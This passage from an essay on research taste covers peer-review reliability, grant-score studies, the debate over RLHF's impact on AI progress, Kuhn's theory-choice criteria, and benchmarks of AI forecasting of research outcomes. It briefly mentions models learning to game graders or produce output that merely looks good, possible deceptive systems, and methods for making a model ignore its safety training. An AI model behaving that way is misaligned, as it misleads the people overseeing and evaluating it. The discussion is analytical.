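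Asking reviewers directly about impact helped somewhat. They had also marked whether each paper could have a major effect on part of the field, and among accepted papers that mark correlated at 0.16 with later citations. Reviewers' stated confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.25, but it accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in citations. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also attracts readers.

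Grant panels have a harder job, since they score a proposal before anyone has done the work. Danielle Li and Leila Agha, in *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), followed more than 130,000 projects that the US National Institutes of Health funded between 1980 and 2008. A panel score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations and 7 per cent fewer publications. Better scores still predicted better results after Li and Agha controlled for the applicants' track records, so the panels were not just rewarding famous names.

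Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the same data in *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity* (2016) and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 funded projects that panels had ranked in the best 20 per cent, and found that the scores barely distinguished productive projects from unproductive ones within this group.

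The two findings are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Restricting the sample to the best-scored projects narrows the range of scores, as it does for accepted papers. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, a correlation of 0.5 across all proposals would shrink to 0.26 among the top fifth. Even with a 15 per cent difference in average citations, many lower-scored projects can still be cited more than higher-scored ones. Li and Agha give good evidence that panel scores contain information. Fang and colleagues' analysis is closer to the choice a panel faces when it can fund only about one proposal in ten and has to pick among the strongest. Neither study shows what the rejected projects would have produced with funding.

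### Training AI from human feedback

In all these studies, more citations count as better. But people agree that some research was hugely influential and still disagree about whether its influence was good. The best-known case in AI alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people choose which of a model's answers they prefer. Researchers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

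Paul Christiano first wrote about reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017, as a step towards aligning more powerful systems. The technique was plainly useful for more than safety. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022 and became one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaplan, 2022) reported that this kind of training improved a model's performance on almost all language tests.

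In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends the decision to work on RLHF. He mainly argues that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until somebody has implemented the basic solution. For instance, people had long predicted that a system trained on human approval would learn to produce output that merely looks good. With a working RLHF system, researchers could watch this happen and test remedies. More ambitious proposals, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, use the same machinery.

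He also thinks the harm was small, because companies could have made their models nearly as useful by training them to imitate good examples, and they would have adopted RLHF sooner or later. Holding it back would have led people to underestimate what AI could do, and the jump would have been more abrupt when they found out. He "wildly" guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

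Conjecture, an AI safety company, answers him point by point in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It argues that so few people work at the frontier of machine learning that an idea that seems obvious to one of them may sit unused for years. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. A small group of enthusiasts of a text-adventure game knew about the technique a few years before it spread, and Conjecture argues that this delay slowed progress considerably. It also argues that if every alignment researcher excused a small acceleration by saying someone else would have caused it anyway, the effects would add up.

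Conjecture also argues that because progress is roughly exponential, a slight push early on can bring disaster much closer. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because if capability doubles every year, a one-off gain of 1 per cent brings every later milestone, however distant, forward by only about five days. The push matters more if it raises the growth rate, for example by attracting money and people. So the argument depends largely on how ChatGPT affected investment, and how much of that effect was due to RLHF.

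Christiano and his readers argued over this in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. One critic estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Christiano attributed more of it to the chat format, the ease of access, and the public's failure to notice how good language models had already become. He thought OpenAI could have trained the system on well-written sample conversations instead, with very similar results.

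The critic later offered Microsoft's chatbot Sydney as some evidence of what chatbots might have been like without RLHF. Sydney apparently lacked RLHF and behaved so erratically that the critic judged it commercially unviable. But the claim about its training was an outsider's guess, and another commenter thought Microsoft had just done the alternative training badly.

Christiano and the critic had the same trouble settling who else would have done the work. Christiano said John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done it anyway. The critic replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have held off if people had warned him that RLHF would speed up commercial AI. The critic wanted to see teams with no link to Christiano's circle adopt the method on their own.

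Christiano and the critic did narrow their disagreement. Once it was clear that the critic was counting total AI investment at $200 to $500 billion a year, Christiano was willing to accept an effect of $10 billion. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT shortened the time until very powerful AI by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated eight to sixteen. Both estimates cover the whole product, so the share due to RLHF research would be smaller.

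Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the early work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters." He can consistently discount the harm because RLHF was coming anyway, yet count the benefit of having it early, if safety researchers gained from the method years before it mattered commercially and companies would have had it by the time it did. But no one can observe when companies would have developed RLHF without the early work.

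The benefits are just as uncertain. Christiano grants that if training AI on human judgements can never be made to work for very capable systems, most of the supposed benefits are not real, which would be a strong argument against the research. He doesn't believe that premise, but he says one of the main open questions is empirical: whether such training would produce a deceptive system despite simple precautions.

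Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), disputes what should count as a benefit. He accepts that RLHF made chatbots politer and more acceptable to users, governments and the press, but he sees this as the problem because it helped set off a furious race. He thinks the main danger of superintelligence is the destructive power it would give whoever has it. Better control over one company's system does little to reduce that danger when armies or terrorists can build others. He therefore believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made catastrophe more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong. Someone who shares his view could accept all of Christiano's estimates and still think the research did harm.

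The years since have not settled the question. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Christiano and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure". Critics could take this as a concession, although Christiano had always presented RLHF as only a first step. Christiano also told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the chance of superintelligence within a year is about one in three if developers do not slow down. If he is right, losing a few weeks matters more than it seemed to in 2023, but so does anything researchers learned early from RLHF, such as how models come to game their graders.

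## When experts differ over what is worth doing, is anyone wrong?

The disagreement over RLHF was mostly about facts that nobody could observe, such as when companies would have adopted the method without Christiano's early work. If those facts were known, somebody would turn out to be wrong. Other disagreements about research would remain even if everyone knew all the facts.

Suppose four reviewers all recommend rejecting the invented probe paper. One has misread it, and thinks the researchers measured the 95 per cent accuracy on the same conversations they used to fit the weights. Another hasn't heard that a second team has already made the probe work on a much larger model. A third knows all this and agrees with the paper's supporters that the work is careful and only modestly important, but gives importance more weight than they do. The last wants AI research to reduce fraud, and a deception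 probe does little for that.

The reviewer who misread the paper would see the mistake on rereading it, and the reviewer who hadn't heard about the second team might change their mind on learning of it. Disagreements caused by careless error or missing information therefore have an answer key in principle, although the information may take years to arrive. No fact about the probe would show that the other two reviewers had chosen the wrong weights or the wrong goal. The editor sees only four votes to reject and cannot tell from them which kind of disagreement lies behind each.

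Real disagreements also have mixed causes. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 AI-written research proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then split into pairs, discussed their differences and revised their scores. Some differences arose because one person had misread a proposal. Others concerned how well a technique would work, which discussion can't settle.

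Before the discussions, two researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53 per cent of the time, when coin flips would give 50. Afterwards, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's revised preferences with those of the two people who had held a separate discussion. Agreement was only 49 per cent overall. Where the researcher felt strongly confident, though, it was 68 per cent, compared with 59 before. The discussions may have helped people work out which of their opinions deserved confidence without bringing the group as a whole any closer together. (The 68 per cent rests on 65 comparisons, so some of the rise could be luck.)

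### The standards scientists share

Scientists share standards for judging one another's work. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) says that a contribution must be plausible and have scientific value, and that it earns further credit for originality, which depends on how much it would surprise other scientists. Scientific value combines accuracy, importance to the wider system of knowledge, and the interest of the subject. A field that is weak in one of these can make up for it with another. In Polanyi's view, physics studies dull things with great accuracy and sweeping theories, while biology is less accurate but studies living things, which are more interesting. He does not say how much interest makes up for a given loss of accuracy.

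The standards also conflict, since originality favours work that departs from what scientists already believe and so seems less plausible to them. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh published some simple experiments suggesting that a hydrogen atom striking a metal wire could transfer up to a hundred electron volts to it. Polanyi thought that this, if true, would have been far more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists he asked could find no fault with the experiments, but none of them believed the result or thought it worth repeating. They appear to have missed nothing, but Polanyi accepted that dismissing implausible results would sometimes suppress good unorthodox work. He thought the risk worth taking to keep out cranks.

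The historian of science Thomas Kuhn explored what follows when such standards conflict. In 1977 Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, named five marks of a good theory:

- accuracy: it agrees with experiments and observations
- consistency: it fits with itself and with other accepted theories
- scope: it explains more than scientists designed it to explain
- simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unrelated
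- fruitfulness: it leads to new findings

Kuhn thought that scientists could share all five criteria and still rationally rank theories differently, because each criterion is imprecise and different criteria often support different theories.

Astronomers met both problems when they had to choose between Ptolemy's earth-centred system and Copernicus's sun-centred one. Accuracy didn't help, because Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, since the physics of the day relied on a stationary earth to explain how stones fall and water pumps work. Which system was simpler depended on what "simpler" meant. Calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system, but to explain roughly why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, Copernicus needed only one circle per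 planet where Ptolemy needed two.

That kind of simplicity mattered to Kepler and Galileo, but it wasn't the most natural kind for astronomers whose job was to calculate positions. Kuhn points out that nobody would have made the sun-centred system more accurate if someone hadn't first found a reason besides accuracy to prefer it.

Even a single criterion can favour both sides. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which supporters of the older phlogiston theory had hardly tried to do. But only the phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Chemists had to decide which success mattered more, and they could disagree without breaking any rule of science.

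### Two editors and two papers

Two editors who can publish only one of two papers may disagree about which to choose, even if they give each paper the same scores out of ten for rigour and importance. One editor might weight rigour at 0.7 and importance at 0.3, while the other reverses the weights.

| | Rigour | Importance | Rigour 0.7, importance 0.3 | Rigour 0.3, importance 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
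| Paper A | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Paper B | 5 | 8 | 5.9 | 7.1 |

The editor who favours rigour calculates 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.5 for paper A and 5.9 for paper B, and publishes A. The other editor scores B at 7.1 and A at 5.5, and publishes B. With equal weights the papers tie at 6.5, so the choice depends entirely on which criterion gets more than half the weight, and neither editor has made a mistake about either paper.

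An editor could also vote for B because of a mistake. If the editor who favours rigour wrongly believed that A had a serious flaw and lowered its rigour score from 9 to 6, A's overall score would be 5.4 and that editor would switch to B. Both editors would then vote for B, but showing that the flaw was harmless would change only the vote of the editor who favours rigour. To find out whether a disagreement has an answer, someone has to ask for the separate scores on each criterion.

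### Is the choice then arbitrary?

Kuhn's critics said he had made theory choice "a matter of mob psychology". If no rule determines which theory scientists should prefer, the winner might just be the one with the more persuasive supporters.

Kuhn replied that his critics had misunderstood him. He agreed with the traditional view that criteria such as accuracy and scope play a vital role, but he saw them as values that influence a choice without determining it. He also distinguished judgement from taste. If someone says he enjoyed a film, his friends can't tell him he is wrong, but if he calls it a potboiler, they can disagree, compare it with other films and perhaps change his mind. Kuhn thought that choosing a theory was like calling the film a potboiler, because other scientists can ask for reasons and challenge them.

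The two editors' example supports part of this reply. A third paper that scored 4 for rigour and 3 for importance would rank below both A and B however the editors weighted the two criteria. Shared criteria can therefore rule out many papers, and the weights matter only when each paper is better than the other in some respect. This may be one reason the NeurIPS committees agreed more about bad papers than about good ones.

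In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, the philosopher John Norton objects to calling standards such as accuracy and simplicity "values." If two people disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong, but they can hold different values without either being wrong. Calling these standards values therefore suggests that scientists may choose them as they please.

Norton's objection seems stronger for theories than for projects. The earth goes round the sun whatever anybody values, so a preference for simple theories can be a good or bad guide to the truth, and its track record may show which. But A and B may both be true, so an editor choosing between them isn't asking which one is. Part of the importance score is a forecast, such as how many people will use the result, and a forecast can be wrong. Even when they know the facts, though, the editors could still disagree about how much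 a widely used result is worth compared with an airtight one.

A different objection uses the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. Suppose each criterion only puts papers in order, without measuring how far apart they are. Three papers rank X, Y, Z on rigour, Y, Z, X on importance, and Z, X, Y on originality. X ranks above Y on two of the three criteria, Y above Z on two, and Z above X on two, so a majority vote among the criteria produces no winner. Arrow showed that, with three or more options, every method of combining rankings either runs into this kind of trouble or breaks some other reasonable-looking condition, such as that no single criterion should always decide.

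The philosopher Samir Okasha applied this to Kuhn's criteria and concluded that they can't determine an overall ranking at all, which goes further than saying they leave the choice open. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* argues that the threat disappears if we take seriously the subjective role Kuhn gave the individual scientist. The two editors avoid the problem by using scores out of ten, which show how much better one paper is than the other. But they had to assume that a point of rigour is comparable with a point of importance, and they found no basis for that in either paper.

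### Certified proofs and the point of mathematics

In mathematics, a proof checker can settle whether a theorem is correct, yet plenty of disagreement remains, and it must be about something else. According to Proofs and Prompts, Fields medallists declared in September 2026 that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, and more than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week.

The declaration, which Tao published, explains why the proxy used to work. Solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified, sometimes until an undergraduate could learn them from a textbook. The signatories complain that AI solutions are often rushed out before anyone has written them up properly or isolated what is new in them. They also worry about students, because supervisors often set a problem to develop a student's skills, and an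 AI system that supplies the answer defeats that purpose.

Tim Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed with much of this but didn't sign. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), he recalls trying at about eleven to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that two positive whole-number cubes never add up to a third, and likewise for all higher powers. He got nowhere, but noticed that if you take the differences between successive powers, then the differences between those, and so on, you eventually get a constant. (The cubes 1, 8, 27 and 64 differ by 7, 19 and 37, which differ by 12 and 18, which differ by 6.) Having found this himself helped him understand polynomials better when he later studied them.

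Gowers objects that mathematicians have different goals. Some solve problems to understand mathematics, and others try to understand it so that they can solve problems. He thinks it has been good to have both, and didn't want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament was "wrong".

The difference in goals mattered less when mathematicians usually had to understand a problem to solve it, because the same work served both goals. AI has made it possible to solve problems without understanding them. But the signatories' priorities are older than AI. Collas (2026) quotes a 1994 essay by William Thurston, also a Fields medallist, who wrote that what mathematicians produce is "human understanding".

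Some of the dispute is about facts that time could settle. The declaration's signatories fear that AI-conceived ideas will never become fully alive without willing mathematicians to develop them. In his reply, Timothy Nguyen expected groups of mathematicians to interpret what AI systems produce, as they already do with some human work. The classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. In ten years, somebody could count how many of this year's AI theorems have reached the textbooks.

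### Looking for an answer key for taste

Research taste is the ability to judge which problems, methods and results are worth pursuing before the outcome is known. *TastyBench* divides it into strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. AI developers want to measure taste and train models to have it, but a test needs right answers, and researchers have tried several substitutes for them.

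In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to read the titles and abstracts of two papers and pick the one with more citations. They used about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had significantly more citations. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the more-cited paper in both orders. Training raised the accuracy of their best model from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 81.6 per cent without that training.

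The trained model also did well on measures it had never trained on. It picked the paper with the higher review score in 88.5 per cent of pairs from ICLR, and the one with more online attention in 86.3 per cent of another set. So it learned something broader than citation habits, though a fashionable topic or an appealing abstract might raise citations, review scores and online attention alike. Because the model sees only the title and abstract, it can't find errors in the rest of the paper, such as a broken proof.

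Tong and colleagues defend their citation-based reference by appealing to the philosopher David Hume, who thought that taste has a standard, set by what qualified critics agree on. But Hume wanted judges who were practised and free of prejudice, and nobody screens the people who cite papers. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations may undervalue papers whose influence comes late.

They then used a trained judge to teach another model to propose research ideas. Three other AI models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained version 81.5 per cent of the time. This suggests that the model learned to propose ideas that both the judge and other AI models favour. Nobody carried out the ideas, and the comparison didn't test whether scientists would like them.

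In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four computing fields up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. They then checked how closely the proposals matched papers published in those fields between January and August 2026. A language model compared each paper with similar proposals on aspects such as the problem, the motivation and the approach, and rarer matches counted for more.

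The agents reached 18 per cent of the human level for matching ideas and 26 per cent for matching the literature cited. The human level is how well the 2026 papers matched one another, which for ideas was only 11 to 14 per cent. The agents therefore covered roughly 2 per cent of the community's ideas on this measure, but the researchers' own ideas also had little in common. Both groups matched more often on problems and motivations than on approaches.

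A proposal that matches no paper might be a good idea that everyone else missed. To test this, Zhong and colleagues had eleven reviewers assess 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing which were which. On a scale of expected success from 0 to 100, the proposals that matched no paper scored 26 points below the corresponding papers, while those that matched one scored 15 points below. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker ideas rather than good ones that others had overlooked.

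That may be right, but the comparison favours the published papers, because their authors had usually tried the idea and failed ideas seldom become papers. The blinding was also weak, since reviewers labelled 86 per cent of the proposals as AI-written, against 39 per cent of the papers. The overall ratings also showed a different pattern, with proposals trailing the papers by about 11 points whether or not the proposals had a human counterpart.

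Among the models, too, matching the community's ideas did not guarantee high ratings from reviewers. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six, matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few but scored 46.9, close to the papers' 49.5. A developer who chose a model by how well it matched the community would therefore have picked the one reviewers rated lowest. However, each model had only about 16 proposals in the review, so the exact order isn't reliable.

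In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) used researchers' own plans as a reference but didn't treat them as correct. They made 80 questions from 19 recent machine learning papers. Each question offered two next steps for a project, one suggested by the project's own researchers and the other taken from a similar paper. Eight models answered every question twice, with the order of the options swapped. Depending on the model, they chose the researchers' suggestion both times in 45 to 67.5 per cent of cases and the alternative both times in 15 to 36 per cent. In the rest, the choice changed with the order.

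The models shared some of their unusual preferences. On 24 of the 80 questions, at least four models consistently chose the alternative to the authors' suggestion. The alternative often meant scaling a method up or testing it more widely. In a small trial, ten human participants chose the authors' suggestion 61 per cent of the time. A simple program that picked whichever option was worded more like the project description would have scored 80 per cent, better than any of the models, without assessing which step was worth taking.

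### AI judges and working scientists

In the largest comparison between AI judges and experts, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate ideas based on their own work. They invited scientists who had together written 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. From each preprint they extracted the puzzle it addressed and the background facts, but left out its hypotheses. They had 26 AI models propose hypotheses from this material, and sent each scientist five to rate on nine-point scales for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue. After discarding careless responses, they had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

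The ratings give some idea of how scientists weigh the criteria. In a statistical model of their willingness to pursue a hypothesis, its probability of being true (coefficient 0.31) counted more than twice as much as its feasibility (0.13) or novelty (0.12). Probability counted most in biology and medicine and least in social science. Bao and colleagues suspect this is because failed experiments cost more in the life sciences. If so, a biologist and a sociologist could weigh the same criteria differently and both be sensible.

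Some differences in the ratings don't seem to reflect sensible weighting. Scientists preferred hypotheses that resembled their own work, even though they rated those hypotheses less novel. Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue any AI hypothesis, although they rated the hypotheses no lower for novelty, feasibility or probability. They may have had less time or fewer uses for new ideas, or they may have disliked these ideas because they knew AI had produced them.

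Bao and colleagues then gave three AI models the same instructions and compared their ratings with the scientists'. No model's ratings correlated with theirs above 0.35 on any scale, so they accounted for at most about 12 per cent of the variation in the scientists' scores. The main problem was that the models put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, including weak ideas that the scientists had scored harshly. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores hardly helped.

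The AI judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. DeepSeek R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' hypotheses 6.20. The corresponding averages from Gemini 2.5 Flash were 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists' ratings don't support that preference, which casts some doubt on the ideas that Tong and colleagues trained a model to propose, since only AI judges rated them. However, Tong and colleagues used newer models and asked about impact rather than novelty.

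Newer models have not clearly done better at judging safety research. Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about. Other researchers' scores agreed with those preferences 77 per cent of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and the rest were statistically indistinguishable from chance. With only 92 pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

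Some of the models' failures arose because they focused on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although Baig and colleagues had told them not to. Fable 5 was 69 per cent accurate on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Its overall accuracy was 60 per cent, so it must have scored far below chance on the 18 pairs that shared a question. This suggests it was consistently applying a standard that the researchers didn't share. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

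Training on experts' ratings can help. Bao and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher. Its biology version was right 69 per cent of the time for novelty, 67 for probability and 62 for feasibility. For comparison, they found that, across 26,731 conference submissions, two independent reviewers preferred the same paper in a pair 61 per cent of the time, which is lower than all three of the model's scores.

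The comparison doesn't show that the model judges better than a scientist. The reviewers compared whole papers by different people, while the model predicted how one author had rated short hypotheses about that author's own topic. A fairer test would have a second expert predict the same author's ratings, but Bao and colleagues leave comparisons with independent experts to later work. Their results do show that scientists' preferences contain a pattern a model can learn. Models trained on a single field did only slightly better than a general one, which fits Polanyi's belief that overlapping specialities keep standards similar across science.

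### Predicting taste and having it

A model that predicted experts' opinions well would be useful because it could sort through thousands of AI-written proposals and discard most of those that experts would reject. Experts are often right to be dismissive, as they apparently were about Rayleigh's experiments.

A model can predict preferences without understanding the reasons for them. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of researchers' earlier choices, the models often based their own choices on the techniques that particular researchers liked. This may be a good way to guess a researcher's choice, but it doesn't help show whether the technique works.

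If accuracy means agreement with experts, a model also gets credit for copying their mistakes. A model trained on which ideas scientists are willing to pursue would learn to favour ideas like those they already have. A model trained on astronomers' opinions in 1550 would have scored well by rating Copernicus's theory poorly, because most astronomers did, though Kepler later showed better taste by disagreeing with them.

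Predictions can also affect what they predict. If funders relied on a model trained on citations, the projects it rated highly would get money, produce papers and collect citations, and the model would look more accurate than it was. Kuhn's example suggests another problem. The sun-centred system survived because a few people weighted the criteria differently from most, and a funder who applied the community's average weights everywhere would be less likely to support such people. Bao and colleagues similarly argue that a model can learn a community's current taste, but the community has to keep revising the criteria.

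A judge would show good taste by disagreeing with the community and being proved right by later results. Researchers can look for such cases when an experiment settles the disagreement, but not when the disagreement is about goals.

A model could keep these questions separate by scoring each criterion and letting its users choose the weights. In Bao and colleagues' tests, models trained only on novelty did no better than chance at predicting feasibility, so a single score would hide real differences. If a model gave paper A 9 for rigour and 4 for importance, an editor would still have to decide whether to choose it over paper B. But if another team failed to replicate A, everyone could see that the 9 was too high, whatever weights they had chosen.

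## Can anyone tell which ideas will work before they are tried?

Some research ideas get an answer key, but only after somebody has tried them. A researcher who proposes a new way to train or prompt a language model usually hopes for a higher score on a benchmark, a standard test that many teams use. Building and testing the idea can take months, so there is time to collect people's forecasts first and grade them later.

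### Forty-five pairs of ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used conference papers to build a test of whether research results can be predicted. Each question describes a goal and two methods, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and the task is to predict which did better. A language model extracted the methods and scores from the papers and described each method without its results. The right answer is the method that won on more benchmarks, and each pair was compared on at least three. Sixteen students checked the questions against the papers in four rounds, over which the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11 to 2.5 per cent.

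That left 1,585 pairs for testing. In every pair, at least one method was newer than the original training data of GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model that Wen and colleagues used. They trained it further on 6,000 older pairs and let it search for earlier papers. It then picked the winner in 77 per cent of the test pairs. Without the extra training, it was right in about 52 per cent, and other leading models of the time did at most slightly better.

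Wen and colleagues gave 45 harder pairs to 25 specialists in language processing, with five specialists for each of five topics. The specialists spent about nine minutes on each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 (48.9 per cent), while the fine-tuned model was right on 29 (64.4 per cent). The best specialists in each topic together scored 60 per cent, but Wen and colleagues chose those five after marking the answers, which inflates the score. If five people each answered nine questions by tossing a coin, the best of them would average about 69 per cent.

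With 45 pairs, each score has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the specialists' true rate could be anywhere from 34 to 63 per cent. The model got seven more pairs right than the specialists did. That lead is about one and a half standard errors if the model's mistakes were unrelated to theirs, so luck could explain it. The 77 per cent figure from the full test is much more precise, but no people took that test.

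The specialists agreed with one another more often than they were right. Individual votes matched the group's majority 75 per cent of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between NeurIPS committees. That comparison overstates the specialists' agreement, because each person's vote counts towards the majority. Five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69 per cent of the time. The gap between 69 and 75 per cent is still too large to be chance, so the specialists apparently shared some sense of what a promising idea looks like, but it didn't help them on these pairs. The NeurIPS experiments could not have shown this because they had no answer key.

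### How the marking affects the scores

Like Tong and colleagues in their citation test, Wen and colleagues gave a model credit only if it chose the winner in both orders. They describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing. But a model that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders only 25 per cent of the time, as Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) note in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*.

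A score of 52 per cent can therefore mean different things. A model that always picked the longer description would never contradict itself, and might score about 50 per cent without any ability to judge the ideas. A model that contradicted itself on 30 per cent of pairs and was right on 74 per cent of the others would also score 52 per cent, but it would have considerable ability to judge them. The specialists answered only once, so the rule could lower the models' scores but not theirs.

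A more serious worry is that a judge could do well by working out which method the authors favoured, without any idea of why it works. Both methods in a pair appear in the same paper, which makes the comparison fairer because the same team tested both. But authors usually compare their own new method with older ones, and they seldom publish when theirs loses. They may also have tuned their own method more carefully.

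Wen and colleagues looked for such shortcuts. The model's accuracy barely depended on whether the newer method had won, and adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing description didn't mislead it. They also had a language model suggest hundreds of superficial features that might influence the predictions, such as how specialised an idea was. Across the 289 they tested, accuracy averaged 81 per cent when the feature pointed to the winner and 69 per cent when it pointed to the loser. The model seems to rely partly on such cues.

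### A smaller model and a larger set

Mule and colleagues took their 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards, which rank methods from many papers on one benchmark, so a pair could include methods from different teams. Before training, Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, was right whichever method was listed first on 20 per cent of the 869 test pairs. After training, it was right on 77.1 per cent. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, without that training, scored 61.1 per cent. The trained model did worse when the two methods' results were close (71 per cent) than when they were further apart (about 85 per cent).

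Some of the model's accuracy may come from learning which kinds of method do well on a particular leaderboard, rather than from forecasting. No idea appears in both the training and the test pairs, but both sets come from the same leaderboards and years. On 705 pairs from other subjects, such as speech synthesis and the properties of molecules, the model scored only 46 per cent, about the same as GPT-5.

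The same model scored 63 per cent on Wen and colleagues' pairs, and a variant trained to reason before answering scored 67, so some of what the models learned carries over. But the variant often gave poor reasons, so a funder could use its verdicts but would learn little from its explanations. For example, it would justify choosing an idea by saying it was more recent when neither description contained a date.

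### Newer models with more to go on

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested five models from late 2026. They had AI models propose 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning competitions, ran the changes, and asked the five models to predict each new score from the existing code, its score and the proposed change. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82 per cent of the time about whether the score would rise or fall, and the weakest, Kimi K3, was right 69 per cent of the time. Some of these predictions may have been easy, because the researchers had asked for half of the changes to make the program worse, and a model might notice which ones.

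Predicting the size of a change was harder. Opus 5.5's forecasts accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in the results. Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimates large changes. When the real change was 2 units, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2, a ratio of 0.61.

This is only a small fault, because a forecaster who can't foresee everything should predict less extreme results than the ones that occur. If the forecasts were the right size on average, the ratio would equal the share of variation they explain, which is 0.49 here. The actual ratio was 0.61, so Opus 5.5's forecasts were slightly too extreme. When it predicted a change of 1 unit, the real change averaged about 0.8 units (0.49 divided by 0.61).

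Past results seem to help forecasters more than extra reasoning does. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws on records of 2,653 AI experiments. When a model could read the records of earlier experiments in the same setting, the correlation between its ranking of new experiments and the true ranking rose from 0.51 to 0.77 on average. In one setting, which compared 13 models, the weakest model with records ranked experiments more accurately than the strongest model without them. Wen and colleagues' specialists had nine minutes, two descriptions and whatever they remembered, which may partly explain why they did so badly.

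People may still be better at knowing when to trust a forecast. *SciPredict* (2026) tested predictions of experimental results in the natural sciences. Models were right 14 to 26 per cent of the time and human experts about 20 per cent. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80 per cent on those they considered predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20 per cent at every level of confidence. Wen and colleagues asked for a verdict on every pair, so a specialist who knew ten answers and guessed the rest would have scored much like one who guessed them all.

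Even a mediocre forecaster can be useful when its mistakes do little harm. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) used a model's predictions to decide which of an AI research agent's many candidate programs to run. The agent took about 15 hours to reach the performance that had previously taken it 24.

### Ideas before and after a hundred hours of work

People usually judge an idea by reading a proposal, and most proposals never get carried out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid 43 researchers to carry out one idea each, chosen at random from topics they knew. The ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, some proposed by researchers and some by an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts in an earlier study had rated the ideas and preferred the AI's. The 43 researchers spent 103 hours on average running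 the experiments and wrote short papers, which 58 reviewers scored without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
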